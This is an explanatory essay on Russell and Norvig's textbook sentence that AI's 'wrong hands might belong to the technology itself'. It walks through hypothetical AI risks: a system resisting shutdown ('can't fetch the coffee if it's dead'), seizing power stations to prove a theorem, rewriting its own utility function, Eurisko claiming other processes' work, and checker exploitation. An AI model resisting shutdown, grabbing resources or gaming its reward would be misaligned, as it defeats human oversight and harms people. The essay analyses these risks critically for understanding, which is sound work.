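# Russell and Norvig's "wrong hands" sentence on the risks of AI

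## The sentence and its place in the textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is a university textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It first appeared in 1995, and new editions followed in 2003, 2009 and 2020. Towards the end of the 2009 third edition, Russell and Norvig discuss the dangers of AI. "Almost any technology has the potential to cause harm in the wrong hands," they write, but AI brings the new problem that "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself".

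The first half of the sentence is about misuse, the harm that people do with a tool. The second half is about harm that an AI system that chooses its own actions could do even if nobody with bad intentions is in charge of it. A rifle, by contrast, does nothing until somebody picks it up. Locks, licences and background checks keep dangerous tools away from people who would misuse them, but they do little when the tool itself is the source of the danger.

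Some later quotations, including the one in Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, have "superintelligence" where Russell and Norvig refer to AI. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. The textbook's sentence is broader because it sets no threshold of ability.

Russell and Norvig are both mainstream figures in the field. Russell earned a degree in physics at Oxford and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, then joined the University of California, Berkeley. Norvig headed the computational sciences division at NASA's Ames Research Center, ran Google's core search algorithms from 2002 to 2005, and was the company's director of research when the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence* came out. The book credits colleagues with the chapters on computer vision and robotics and with part of a chapter on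 language. It credits nobody else with the chapter that contains the sentence, so the sentence is Russell and Norvig's joint work.

The book's reach gives the sentence much of its weight. In the preface to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2003) counted more than 600 universities and colleges that had adopted the first edition. The *Artificial Intelligence* page at InformIT, an online bookshop, places them in 60 countries. By the third edition, Russell and Norvig's list had passed 1,000 schools. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the figure as 1,200 and ranks the book 22nd among the most-cited publications in computer science. Wikipedia's *Artificial Intelligence* article on the textbook gives more than 1,350. These figures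 count institutions, so they don't show how many students reached chapter 26.

### What the book means by an agent

Russell and Norvig define AI as the study of agents, which are systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. Formally, an agent implements a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action, and much of the book covers different ways to build that function. In chapter 26 of the 2003 edition, *Philosophical Foundations*, they describe AI as the quest for the best agent program on a given machine. They argue that AI, defined this way, is almost trivially possible. A machine with k bits of storage can hold exactly 2ᵏ different programs, so one could in principle find the best by testing them all, although nobody could finish testing them for any large k.

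"Best" needs a yardstick, and in the book's chapters on decision-making the yardstick is a utility function: a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. An agent can seldom be sure what its action will lead to. So for each action it multiplies the number for every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, U(s) is the utility of that outcome, and EU(a) is the action's expected utility. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Other fields use the same idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise utility, all with much the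 same methods.

The probabilities depend on the current state of the world, which the agent has to work out from what it perceives. This task is called state estimation. *Robotics*, chapter 25 of the third edition, includes a small example among its exercises. A robot is in one of four places, each equally likely at the start. A yes-or-no sensor gives a positive reading 80 per cent of the time in the first place, 40 per cent in the second, and 10 per cent in each of the other two. If the reading is positive, the robot multiplies the starting probability of each place by the sensor figure for that place, then rescales the results to add up to one. That gives about 57 per cent for the first place, 29 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for each of the others. If the robot has moved since its last reading, it updates the old estimate with a model of what its motors do before it uses the new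 reading.

Suppose the first place has a charging socket, and the designers score a successful connection at 10, a collision with a bare wall at −5, and staying put at 0. Before the sensor reading, trying to plug in has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5, or −1.25, so the robot stays where it is. After the reading, the expected utility is about 3.6, so the robot tries. If the designers had scored a collision at −20, it would have been about −2.9, and the robot would not have moved. The robot does the same arithmetic even if the sensor figures are inaccurate or the scores don't match what its owner cares about.

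"The technology itself" can have hands in a partly literal sense. The robotics chapter, which comes directly before the one with the sentence, opens with a joke about agents "endowed with physical effectors with which to do mischief". Effectors are the arms, legs and wheels through which a robot exerts force. One of the chapter's examples is a one-ton robot arm that has to screw in a light bulb and will very easily crush it unless force sensors measure the grip. But an agent can also act without a body. In the 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig mention AI programs that already decided credit card applications and looked for fraud. Such programs affect people's lives through what they approve or refuse.

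The sentence does not depend on machines having minds either. Most of chapter 26 in the 2003 edition is about whether they can, and it covers the best-known arguments, including John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese answers by following a rule book. Russell and Norvig end up agreeing with Alan Turing, who thought consciousness was a real puzzle but had little relevance to the practice of AI. They want programs that behave intelligently, and leave others to decide whether the intelligence is real or simulated. A reader who agrees with Searle, and thinks that no program understands anything, can still accept the warning, because an agent acts on its estimates and utilities whether or not it understands anything.

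### The six risks of section 26.3

The sentence is in section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence". In the 2003 version, Russell and Norvig begin by saying that they have so far discussed whether people can develop AI, and must also consider whether people should. They write that researchers have a moral duty to redirect their work if the effects are more likely to be bad than good. They compare AI with earlier inventions that had unintended effects. The internal combustion engine brought air pollution, and nuclear fission brought Chernobyl and the threat of global destruction. The opening words of the sentence, about "almost any technology", fit this comparison, but the second half does not, because engines and reactors do not choose what to do.

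In the third edition the section takes up six risks, in this order:

1. People might lose their jobs to machines.
2. They might have too much leisure, or too little.
3. They might no longer feel that human beings are unique.
4. Somebody might put AI to undesirable ends.
5. It might become hard to hold anyone accountable for what AI systems do.
6. "The success of AI might mean the end of the human race."

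Russell and Norvig are not alarmist about every risk on their list. They are almost cheerful about jobs in the 2003 text. They allow that one could say AI programs in the credit industry had displaced thousands of workers, but argue that those jobs would not exist without the programs, because human labour would make each transaction too expensive.

By MIRI's count, the third edition gives each of the first five risks one or two paragraphs and the sixth about three and a half pages. The sentence opens those pages, and Russell and Norvig then ask whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software and look at three possible sources of the extra risk. InformIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) lists the book at 1,152 pages, so the discussion takes up about 0.3 per cent of it. Russell and Norvig plainly thought the last risk needed more argument than the other five. That does not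 make it the likeliest, since extinction needs more explanation than a familiar risk such as unemployment.

### From one edition to the next

People usually cite the sentence from the third edition, so it appears to date from 2009. The section's history is a reason to be cautious about that date.

| Edition | Where the authors take up the dangers of AI | Fourth risk in the list | Last risk in the list |
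|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Closing section, "What If We Do Succeed?" | No list of risks in a section on ethics | No list of risks in a section on ethics |
| 2003 | New section 26.3, from page 960 | Loss of privacy rights | End of the human race |
| 2009 | Section 26.3, under the same title | Use of AI for undesirable ends | End of the human race |

The worry about success dates back to the textbook's first edition. In *Human Compatible*, his book for general readers, Russell (2019) recalls that the first edition closed with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusions. The third edition also ends with a version of this question, "What If AI Does Succeed?", as the last section of the chapter after the one on ethics.

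In the preface to the 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig list the section on ethics among the most notable changes from the first edition. The section already had six risks, and the heading of the sixth, about the end of the human race, was word for word the same as in the third edition. So the heading is at least as old as 2003, and the sentence that opens the discussion under it may be too. A citation to the third edition shows only that the sentence was written by 2009, so it does not support the claim that the sentence was "first published in 2009".

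The third edition's preface does not settle the matter either. Russell and Norvig list the major changes since 2003, including changes to planning, machine learning and Web search, but do not mention section 26.3, which might mean that they left it largely alone. But they also estimate that about a fifth of the material is brand new and say that they largely rewrote the rest, so they could easily have added a new sentence to an old section, or a new argument after an old sentence. They thank many people for comments, including Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but do not specify which chapters either man commented on. Both had by then published essays on how an advanced machine's goals could go wrong, and Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute that became MIRI.

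One change between the two lists affects how the sentence reads. In 2003 the fourth risk was the loss of privacy, and none of the six headings named deliberate misuse. In the third edition the fourth risk is the use of AI for undesirable ends. From then on, each half of the sentence corresponds to an item in the list, with the fourth covering people's wrong hands and the sixth covering the machine's. Readers of the third edition have already read about misuse two headings before they reach the sentence, so they can see that Russell and Norvig are now discussing something else.

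State estimation also became more prominent in the third edition (2009). Russell and Norvig explain in the new preface that they introduce the idea early, in the chapters on search and planning, and add probabilities later. Readers therefore reach section 26.3 with more practice in thinking about an agent whose picture of the world may be incomplete.

For the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig added or expanded material on privacy, fairness and safe AI, and moved the philosophical discussion to chapter 27. A reference to "section 26.3" is therefore correct for the second and third editions but not the fourth. By then they had also changed their account of objectives, which the utility function had previously supplied. Russell argues that people can rarely specify completely and correctly what they want from a machine.

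Sources also differ on the years of the third and fourth editions. The third went on sale on 11 December 2009 with a copyright date of 2010, and writers use both years. The fourth came out in 2020, but it appears as 2019 in the list of Russell's books at the front of *Human Compatible*, which went to press before the new edition was ready, and as 2021 in the note on Russell that accompanies his essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

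## The argument that follows the sentence

After the remark about wrong hands, Russell and Norvig describe three sources of extra risk, in a passage that MIRI quotes at length. An agent can misjudge the state of the world, pursue a badly written utility function, or learn behaviour that nobody intended. The first two can do harm in a system that never changes after its designers finish it, but only a system that learns can acquire faults that its designers did not put there.

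### False alarms

Russell and Norvig's example of bad state estimation is a missile defence system that falsely detects an attack and launches a counterattack that kills billions of people. Estimates can go wrong because, as Russell and Norvig point out in *Robotics*, sensors are noisy and a robot's cameras cannot see around corners.

Some invented numbers show how the error could arise. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, and the radar raises the alarm in 99 per cent of attacks but also on one in 10,000 days without an attack. An alarm then means an attack only about 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose the designers believed that the radar gave a false alarm on only one in 100 million days without an attack. With that figure in its model, the system will treat the same alarm as 99 per cent certain to mean an attack and may well fire, even if its utility function and arithmetic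 are correct.

The machine launches the missiles, so in one sense the "wrong hands" are its own, but people supplied the bad figure and let the system fire without asking anyone. An officer who trusted the same figure could start the same war. Russell and Norvig make this point themselves, and they do not treat false alarms as a danger peculiar to AI. They recommend checks and balances so that a single bad estimate cannot spread through the whole system. If a launch requires alarms from two such radars that fail independently, a false double alarm happens on one quiet day in 100 million, and a double alarm really does make an attack about 99 per cent certain. The protection is much weaker if both radars can mistake the same flock of geese for missiles.

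### Minimising suffering

A system with perfect estimates can still do terrible harm if its utility function is wrong. Russell and Norvig imagine designers who want a machine to minimise human suffering, and who write this as a reward that the machine adds up over time:

U = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …, where Rₜ = −(total human suffering in year t)

The best possible score in any year is zero. Russell and Norvig assume that people will always find a way to suffer, even in paradise, so only a year with no people can score zero. The machine's best decision is therefore to "terminate the human race as soon as possible".

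Killing everyone would presumably cause suffering too, so the machine's choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a million people live in a near-paradise where each suffers 0.01 units a year, so the machine loses 10,000 points annually. If a violent end causes 5 units of suffering per person, the machine loses 5 million points once by killing everyone. Over 100 years of near-paradise it loses only 1 million points, so a machine with that horizon leaves people alone. Over 1,000 years it loses 10 million, and extinction scores better. The two options break even at 500 years. If the method is painless, extinction loses no points and scores better over any horizon, however short.

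The obvious fix is to reward the machine for well-being as well as penalize it for suffering. The table compares the two functions, using invented yearly figures for four worlds.

| World | People | Suffering per person | Well-being per person | Score: minus suffering | Score: well-being minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 million | 2 | 5 | −2 million | +3 million |
| Near-paradise | 1 million | 0.01 | 8 | −10,000 | +7.99 million |
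| Crowded | 100 million | 2 | 2.1 | −200 million | +10 million |
| Empty | 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Under the new function, the empty world still scores zero, but three worlds now score higher. Extinction no longer gets the top score as long as the machine can give people more well-being than suffering. But the crowded world scores higher than the near-paradise, even though everyone in it is only just better off than not existing. The machine can also raise the score by getting rid of anyone whose suffering outweighs their well-being.

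Other repairs also have faults. If the designers keep the original function but forbid killing, the machine can put everyone under permanent anaesthetic, or prevent births and wait. If they tell it to minimise average suffering, it can kill everybody except the person who suffers least. These examples show that designers can block the outcome they have thought of and still leave the machine free to choose one they haven't, though they don't prove that a good function is impossible.

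The designers made the mistake here, more clearly than in the missile case, but they meant well and the machine does exactly what they wrote. The textbook's phrase therefore fits, because the only hands that kill anyone are the machine's. A machine clever enough to end the human race might realise that its designers did not want this, but the knowledge would change nothing unless its utility function gave some weight to what they wanted. Russell later based his proposed remedy on this gap.

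### Learning and the intelligence explosion

Russell and Norvig regard learning as the most serious source of risk and the only one unique to AI. An agent's learning function changes its program in response to experience, and the agent may "evolve into a system with unintended behavior". Designers can inspect a utility function before they switch the machine on, but not what the machine will have learned after five years in places they never visited. This is therefore the case in which the "wrong hands" most clearly belong to the machine, although people still chose the learning method and decided where to use it.

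The word "unique" makes sense as a comparison with traditional software, which is the comparison Russell and Norvig make. People, companies and armies also learn bad habits. But people cannot redesign their own brains, and much of the rest of the argument is about the possibility that an AI could redesign itself.

Russell and Norvig quote the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

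Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is too strong. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the machine after 50 generations is about 117 times as capable as the first. But if improvements get harder to find, and each gain is half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Good's premises establish that machines could improve machines, but whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which is an empirical question.

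The proviso about docility matters even if the improvement is slow. A flaw in the first machine's utility function can pass to its successors, each better than the last at acting on it. A successor can also end up with a different function if its predecessor makes a mistake in the redesign.

### Asimov, Yudkowsky and friendliness

Russell and Norvig then mention the writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. They return to the dangers and discuss the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself unless that would conflict with the first two.

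Russell and Norvig consider how anyone would implement these sensible-sounding laws. They discuss a story in which a robot is ordered to fetch some selenium from a dangerous place. As it gets closer, the danger grows and self-protection makes it turn back. As it retreats, the danger fades and obedience makes it return, so it ends up walking in circles. The robot is evidently weighing its laws against each other, much as an agent with a utility function would. This raises the problem of how much weight each law should get. If harm to a person counted as infinitely bad, a robot could never let anyone cross a road, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident multiplied by infinity is infinite. Somebody therefore has to choose a finite penalty.

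Russell and Norvig turn to Yudkowsky for a more detailed approach. His term "Friendly AI" means AI with a built-in desire not to harm people. They report his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but recognise that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will learn and change.

Russell and Norvig use two examples to show that a utility function is dangerous whether or not it can change. For the fixed case, they write that if people in 1800 had built a super-powerful agent and given it the prevailing morals of the time, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and abolish women's right to vote. For the changeable case, they imagine a machine that learns that people think it is moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive. It then observes that human brains are primitive compared with its own, and concludes that it may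 kill humans. The machine has reasoned consistently from a principle that people sometimes state but never meant to apply to themselves.

The 1800 machine needed to accept moral correction, but the insect machine needed to resist a moral conclusion, so designers would have to say in advance which changes count as improvements. That is close to the problem they hoped learning would solve.

### The 2011 dispute over "mechanism design"

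Between their report of Yudkowsky's view and these examples, Russell and Norvig write, "Thus the challenge is one of mechanism design", and describe a mechanism for developing AI systems under "checks and balances". In 2011, a reader objected to both phrases in the comments on *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a forum post about the third edition.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Nobody gains by bidding less than the object is worth to them, so honest bids are the best policy. "Checks and balances" usually refers to branches of government that restrain one another. Both ideas involve several agents, and the reader was fairly sure that Yudkowsky did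 not think the challenge lay there.

Another commenter replied that an introductory textbook need not use every term in its technical sense. The objector was unconvinced, since Russell and Norvig had already spent about five pages explaining mechanism design in section 17.6. The objector concluded that they must have either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without drawing attention to it. The objector preferred the textbook's view and thought that Yudkowsky dismissed solutions with many agents too quickly.

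The work in dispute, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, divides the ways of failing to build a friendly AI into technical failure, where the system does not work as its builders expect, and philosophical failure, where they set out to build the wrong thing. Both are mistakes in building a single system, so rival agents that keep each other in line would not be the natural remedy for either. The objector was therefore right that mechanism design is a poor label for Yudkowsky's approach.

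It is less clear that the textbook misstates Yudkowsky. Russell and Norvig write "he asserts" only of the claims about building friendliness in and expecting flaws. The sentence about mechanism design begins with "Thus" and can be read as their own conclusion. Earlier in the same discussion, they had used "checks and balances" about missile defence to mean safeguards that catch a single error, an engineering idea that has little to do with rival powers. They probably added their own gloss without clearly marking where Yudkowsky's view stopped, so it is safer to cite the textbook for his opinion only up to "Thus".

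Sotala and Gloor (2017) cite the chapter for a different point, the danger that an AI kills people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Russell and Norvig discuss that danger too, but they take their examples from Omohundro and Minsky.

### Chess and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2008 Omohundro argued that even a chess program could be a risk to society, even if it hated nobody. A chess program cannot win games while it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. More computing power would help it find better moves, so it also has a reason to take over other computers. Protecting itself and gathering resources are useful steps towards almost any goal, including a harmless one.

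Russell and Norvig attribute a similar idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The hypothesis is a mathematical one from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. In a later version of the story, LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material and wipes out humanity in the process. The entry traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

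The expected-utility formula shows the danger. Suppose the machine's utility function assigns 1 to a proof and 0 to everything else. The machine has a 90 per cent chance of success, and another power station would raise that to 90.1 per cent. Seizing the station raises expected utility by 0.001, and the function subtracts nothing for the hospital that loses its electricity. The same reasoning applies to the next power station and the one after that. Even a finished proof need not end the process, since the machine can always use more computers to check for a mistake. Russell and Norvig conclude that a program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself, even if its owners only want it to "play chess or prove theorems".

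An AI system has since helped to prove this theorem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, gives the best account of why the proof is correct. They confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

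Minsky's story is about a machine that pursues one goal without limit. Claude was not such a machine, so the fact that it took nobody's power station while working on the Riemann hypothesis does not show that Minsky was wrong. Alpöge was in charge of the project. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he describes how he combined two ideas and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the result to "judicious and patient prompting".

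*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes an earlier failure that makes the contrast clearer. A member of staff told Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not succeed, but it improved a known result on how many of the zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis. Minsky's machine would have no use for a partial result and would look for more computers to find the proof.

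An observation supports one theory over another only if it is more probable under the first. A supervised project with a person steering it would very probably end quietly whether or not Minsky was right about machines with a single unlimited goal. The ratio of the two probabilities is close to one, so a quiet ending is almost no evidence for or against his scenario. A real test would need a system with no goal but the proof, no built-in stopping point and the ability to acquire resources for itself, and running one outside a secure simulation would be reckless.

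The proof does count against a cruder worry, that any AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be dangerous just to have around. Häggström recalls Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, saying in 2024 that such an AI "is not one I'd want to meet". On the day of the announcement, Sutherland used Claude's coding tool to check the proof. All 175,187 modules compiled without an error, according to his log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026).

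A smaller worry, also about goals, was that a system whose only aim is to get a proof past the checker might exploit a bug in the checker. This would be a minor version of the suffering example, since the system would meet its goal perfectly without doing what anybody wanted. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes how people began to worry about this as AI systems wrote longer proofs. Breitner, who created one of the checkers that the communities used, has not yet seen an AI agent try it unless somebody asked it to.

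Yudkowsky draws a darker lesson from the proof, but it concerns Good's explosion more than Minsky's machine. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything with a definite test of success, including making AI better at making AI. Häggström shares the fear. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks they may be right, but that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A machine limited to those fields may still be enough for Good's argument, provided that it can design a better machine.

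## How the sentence has been quoted, altered and disputed

Some of the first people to celebrate section 26.3 left out the sentence about wrong hands. Luke Muehlhauser, who soon afterwards became head of MIRI, wrote *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* in 2011 to tell other forum members that a mainstream textbook had taken up their concerns. He listed the six risks and quoted long extracts, starting with Russell and Norvig's question about whether an AI system is riskier than ordinary software, which comes after the wrong-hands sentence. MIRI's 2013 article quotes nearly the same extracts, starting in the same place.

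Muehlhauser and MIRI were mainly pleased about the recognition. Muehlhauser pointed out that Friendly AI appears as early as page 27, where Russell and Norvig cite Yudkowsky and Omohundro and promise to return to the subject in chapter 26. One commenter thought the idea had just got "a huge increase in legitimacy" and could not think of a bigger boost. Nobody quoted the "wrong hands" sentence, perhaps because it doesn't mention Yudkowsky and these readers would have learned nothing new from it, since they already believed that the technology itself could be the danger.

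The comments also point out a misleading extract in Muehlhauser's post. I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine runs straight into Russell and Norvig's own remark about Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity". Good was writing long before Vinge took up the subject, and a reader who checked Good's paper confirmed that the remark was not in it. MIRI ended the quotation where Good's words ended.

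Scholars can also cite the section without quoting the sentence. Menezes (2016) mentions in one line of *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that the standard textbook examines the risk of unintended behaviour in a system that learns, and he lists the 2003 edition among his references. Such a citation is good evidence that Russell and Norvig discussed the risk, but it doesn't show how the sentence was worded or when it was written.

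### "Superintelligence" in Wikipedia

An early copy of Wikipedia's article on existential risk includes the sentence, but with "(superintelligence)" where the book refers to AI. The copy has a maintenance notice from May 2018, so it dates from then or later, though the passage may be older. Wikipedia's editors usually record the day they looked up a source. That date is 15 May 2016 in both notes supporting the description of the book as the standard undergraduate textbook, which is in the same sentence as the quotation. Notes on the next few lines give November 2017 and February 2018. The quotation was therefore probably added between 2016 and 2018, but the dates can't narrow this down further because an editor could have added it to an older line.

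The early copy has "superintelligence" in round brackets. By convention, square brackets inside a quotation contain an editor's words and round ones contain the author's, so a reader could easily have thought that Russell and Norvig wrote "(superintelligence)" themselves. By May 2023 the Wikipedia article had square brackets, and it still does. Readers can now tell that somebody changed the wording, but not what it was before.

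| Work | Date | What it takes from the textbook | The sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* | 2011 | List of risks and long extracts | Absent |
| MIRI | 2013 | Nearly the same extracts | Absent |
| Menezes | 2016 | One line on unintended behaviour | Absent |
| Wikipedia, early copy | May 2018 or later | Quotations and paraphrase | "Superintelligence" in round brackets |
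| Wikipedia, later copy | May 2023 | Quotations and paraphrase | "Superintelligence" in square brackets |

Wikipedia's editors changed more than one word. Just before the quotation, they apply the phrase "might mean the end of the human race" to superintelligence, whereas the book's heading applies it to the success of AI. They also rework the three sources of risk. They replace a mistaken estimate of the state of the world with an unnoticed bug, like those that have ruined space probes, and a badly written utility function with a specification that fails in a new situation. Their example of the latter is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved well in testing but made offensive remarks when users baited it. The third source, learning, is nearly unchanged.

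According to the same article, all three problems become catastrophes "rather than nuisances" if a superintelligence predicts that people will try to shut it off and outwits them. Russell and Norvig's missile defence system could be quite unintelligent and still cause a catastrophe.

Wikipedia's substitution narrows the book's claim from any AI system that chooses its own actions to machines far more capable than people. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or centuries away, can dismiss Wikipedia's version without considering the book's. Wikipedia's own article describes a case that the narrower claim leaves out. In 1982 a program called Eurisko rewarded its internal processes for appearing to come up with valuable concepts. The process that won had no concepts of its own and got itself credited with other processes' work. Nobody was hurt and nobody would call Eurisko a superintelligence,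 but it is a small example of a system going wrong without anyone misusing it.

The editors' gloss, "superintelligence", belongs outside the quotation marks, but it is reasonable for a reader who cares only about extinction. The heading above the sentence is about human extinction, and Russell and Norvig soon move on to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Russell also used the narrower term, at least in the headline of *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

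### Are the most capable machines the most dangerous?

The substitution also encourages readers to assume that danger rises steadily with ability. Menezes disputes that assumption, arguing that a sufficiently capable machine designed by humans will discover how to alter its own utility function and will then stop doing anything.

His example is a sliding-block puzzle, with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three grid. The program gets its score from this function, where n is the number of moves so far:

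u = 100 − n if the tiles are in order, and u = −n if they are not

In his example the program needs at least two moves to put the tiles in order, so the best possible score is 98. If the program can also rewrite the function to return infinity however the tiles are arranged, it will do that and leave the tiles alone, because no solution to the puzzle can score higher.

Designers could try to protect the function, but Menezes replies that a superintelligence can by definition get round any protection they devise. Among machines designed by humans, the dangerous ones are then those clever enough to do harm but not clever enough to break the protection. He accepts the odd consequence that better protection makes a machine more dangerous. He does not extend the comforting part of his conclusion to machines that evolve under competition, because evolution favours whatever persists.

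The weak point in Menezes's argument is which function is used to evaluate the rewrite. The program still has its old function when it decides whether to make the change. If rewriting takes one move and leaves the tiles out of order, the old function scores it at −1, compared with 98 for solving the puzzle. A program that evaluates outcomes with its current function will therefore not rewrite it. Wikipedia makes a similar point with Gandhi, who would not want to take a pill that made him want to kill people. Menezes's program behaves as he describes only if its designers built it to maximize whatever number the function will return later. Some designs may work like that, but his claim that every system with a utility function would behave this way is too strong.

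### People as the wrong hands

Another objection accepts that AI can do great harm but holds that the "wrong hands" are never the machine's own. This objection predates the textbook. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that a machine endangers society only through "what man makes of it". The introduction to an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the remark with approval. Pinker shares Wiener's belief in the strength of ideas against the encroachment of technology.

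Pinker's own argument is about motives. He complains that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributes human despots and killers to natural selection acting on one species of primate, and sees no reason why every intelligent system should resemble them. According to Wikipedia, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, argued similarly that evolution gave people a drive for self-preservation and that there is no reason to build it into robots. Michael Chorost went further in *Slate* in 2016, arguing that software cannot want anything and so has no impetus to act.

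If machines have no motives, any malice must come from somebody who owns or builds them. This view explains a lot of real harm, including fraud, surveillance and propaganda, and governments can use it to find who is responsible. It also makes it harder for a bank whose program refuses loans unfairly to blame the program. Russell and Norvig worried about such excuses themselves, since loss of accountability is the fifth risk on their list. Saying that the technology has hands of its own could make that risk worse.

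Chorost may be right that software wants nothing, but the reply is that a machine can do harm without a motive, just as a chess program can beat people without wanting to win. Russell's best-known illustration, which Wikipedia quotes, is a robot told to fetch the coffee: "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Like Omohundro's chess program, the robot has to stay switched on to do its job, whether or not it fears death.

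Russell also gives a more general version of the argument. If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a controller can set a power station's output anywhere from 0 to 100 units. Each unit earns £10 and warms the river by 0.1 degrees, and the fish die if the river warms by more than 4 degrees. If the objective includes only money, presumably because the designers forgot the fish, the controller sets output to 100 units and the river warms by 10 degrees. If the designers had added a 4-degree limit, the controller would have set output to 40 units.

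Pinker's objection works against anyone who thinks that intelligent machines will naturally want power. It is much weaker against the textbook, because the machine that minimises suffering kills everyone without wanting power.

A sceptic can still answer, correctly, that people wrote the bad objective, so this too is "what man makes of it". On this reading, Wiener's remark is compatible with Russell and Norvig's sentence, because his remark concerns who is to blame and their sentence concerns what does the damage. If a dog bites a child, a court may rightly hold the owner responsible, but the dog still did the biting, and fining the owner doesn't teach anyone how to train it.

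The practical disagreement is over how to prevent harm. Keeping AI away from criminals helps prevent them from misusing it, but it does not stop a well-meaning company from giving a system a badly chosen objective. That company needs better ways to specify what it wants, tests that reveal unexpected behaviour, and a means of stopping the system. Even a perfectly obedient machine can do harm if it obeys a dictator.

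### When both are true

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) covers both dangers. A few powerful actors could use AI for automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance. Autonomous systems could also pursue undesirable goals, and people might be unable to control them. As a precedent for the second danger, the paper cites computer worms, which have long been able to spread and avoid detection. Worms are a useful example because they have no minds and are written by people.

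The same paper describes how each danger can make the other worse. Companies, governments and armed forces that are afraid of falling behind might cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions, so ordinary human rivalry would make it easier for a faulty system to cause harm. In the other direction, an AI system might influence decision-makers or form coalitions with people, who would then do some of its work. In a case like that, it would be hard, and perhaps not very useful, to say whose hands were the wrong ones.

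*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a study of 272 experts that uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. One of its risk categories puts the point in terms of capabilities, covering AI systems with dangerous abilities such as hacking, weapons development and manipulation. Under the category's definition, malicious people, misaligned systems or a system failure could cause mass harm.

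The skill that lets a criminal break into a hospital's network would also help a misaligned system that was after more computing power. If the hospital fixes the flaw, it shuts out both, and its engineers don't have to settle the argument between Pinker and Russell first. Other defences are more specific, such as identity checks on customers, which may stop the criminal but will not stop a system that its own developer is running.

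In September 2026 Anthropic reported blocking what may have been attempts by several users to use its models for research relevant to biological weapons. Wiener's remark fits such a case well, because a model might do much of the scientific work but people would choose its purpose.

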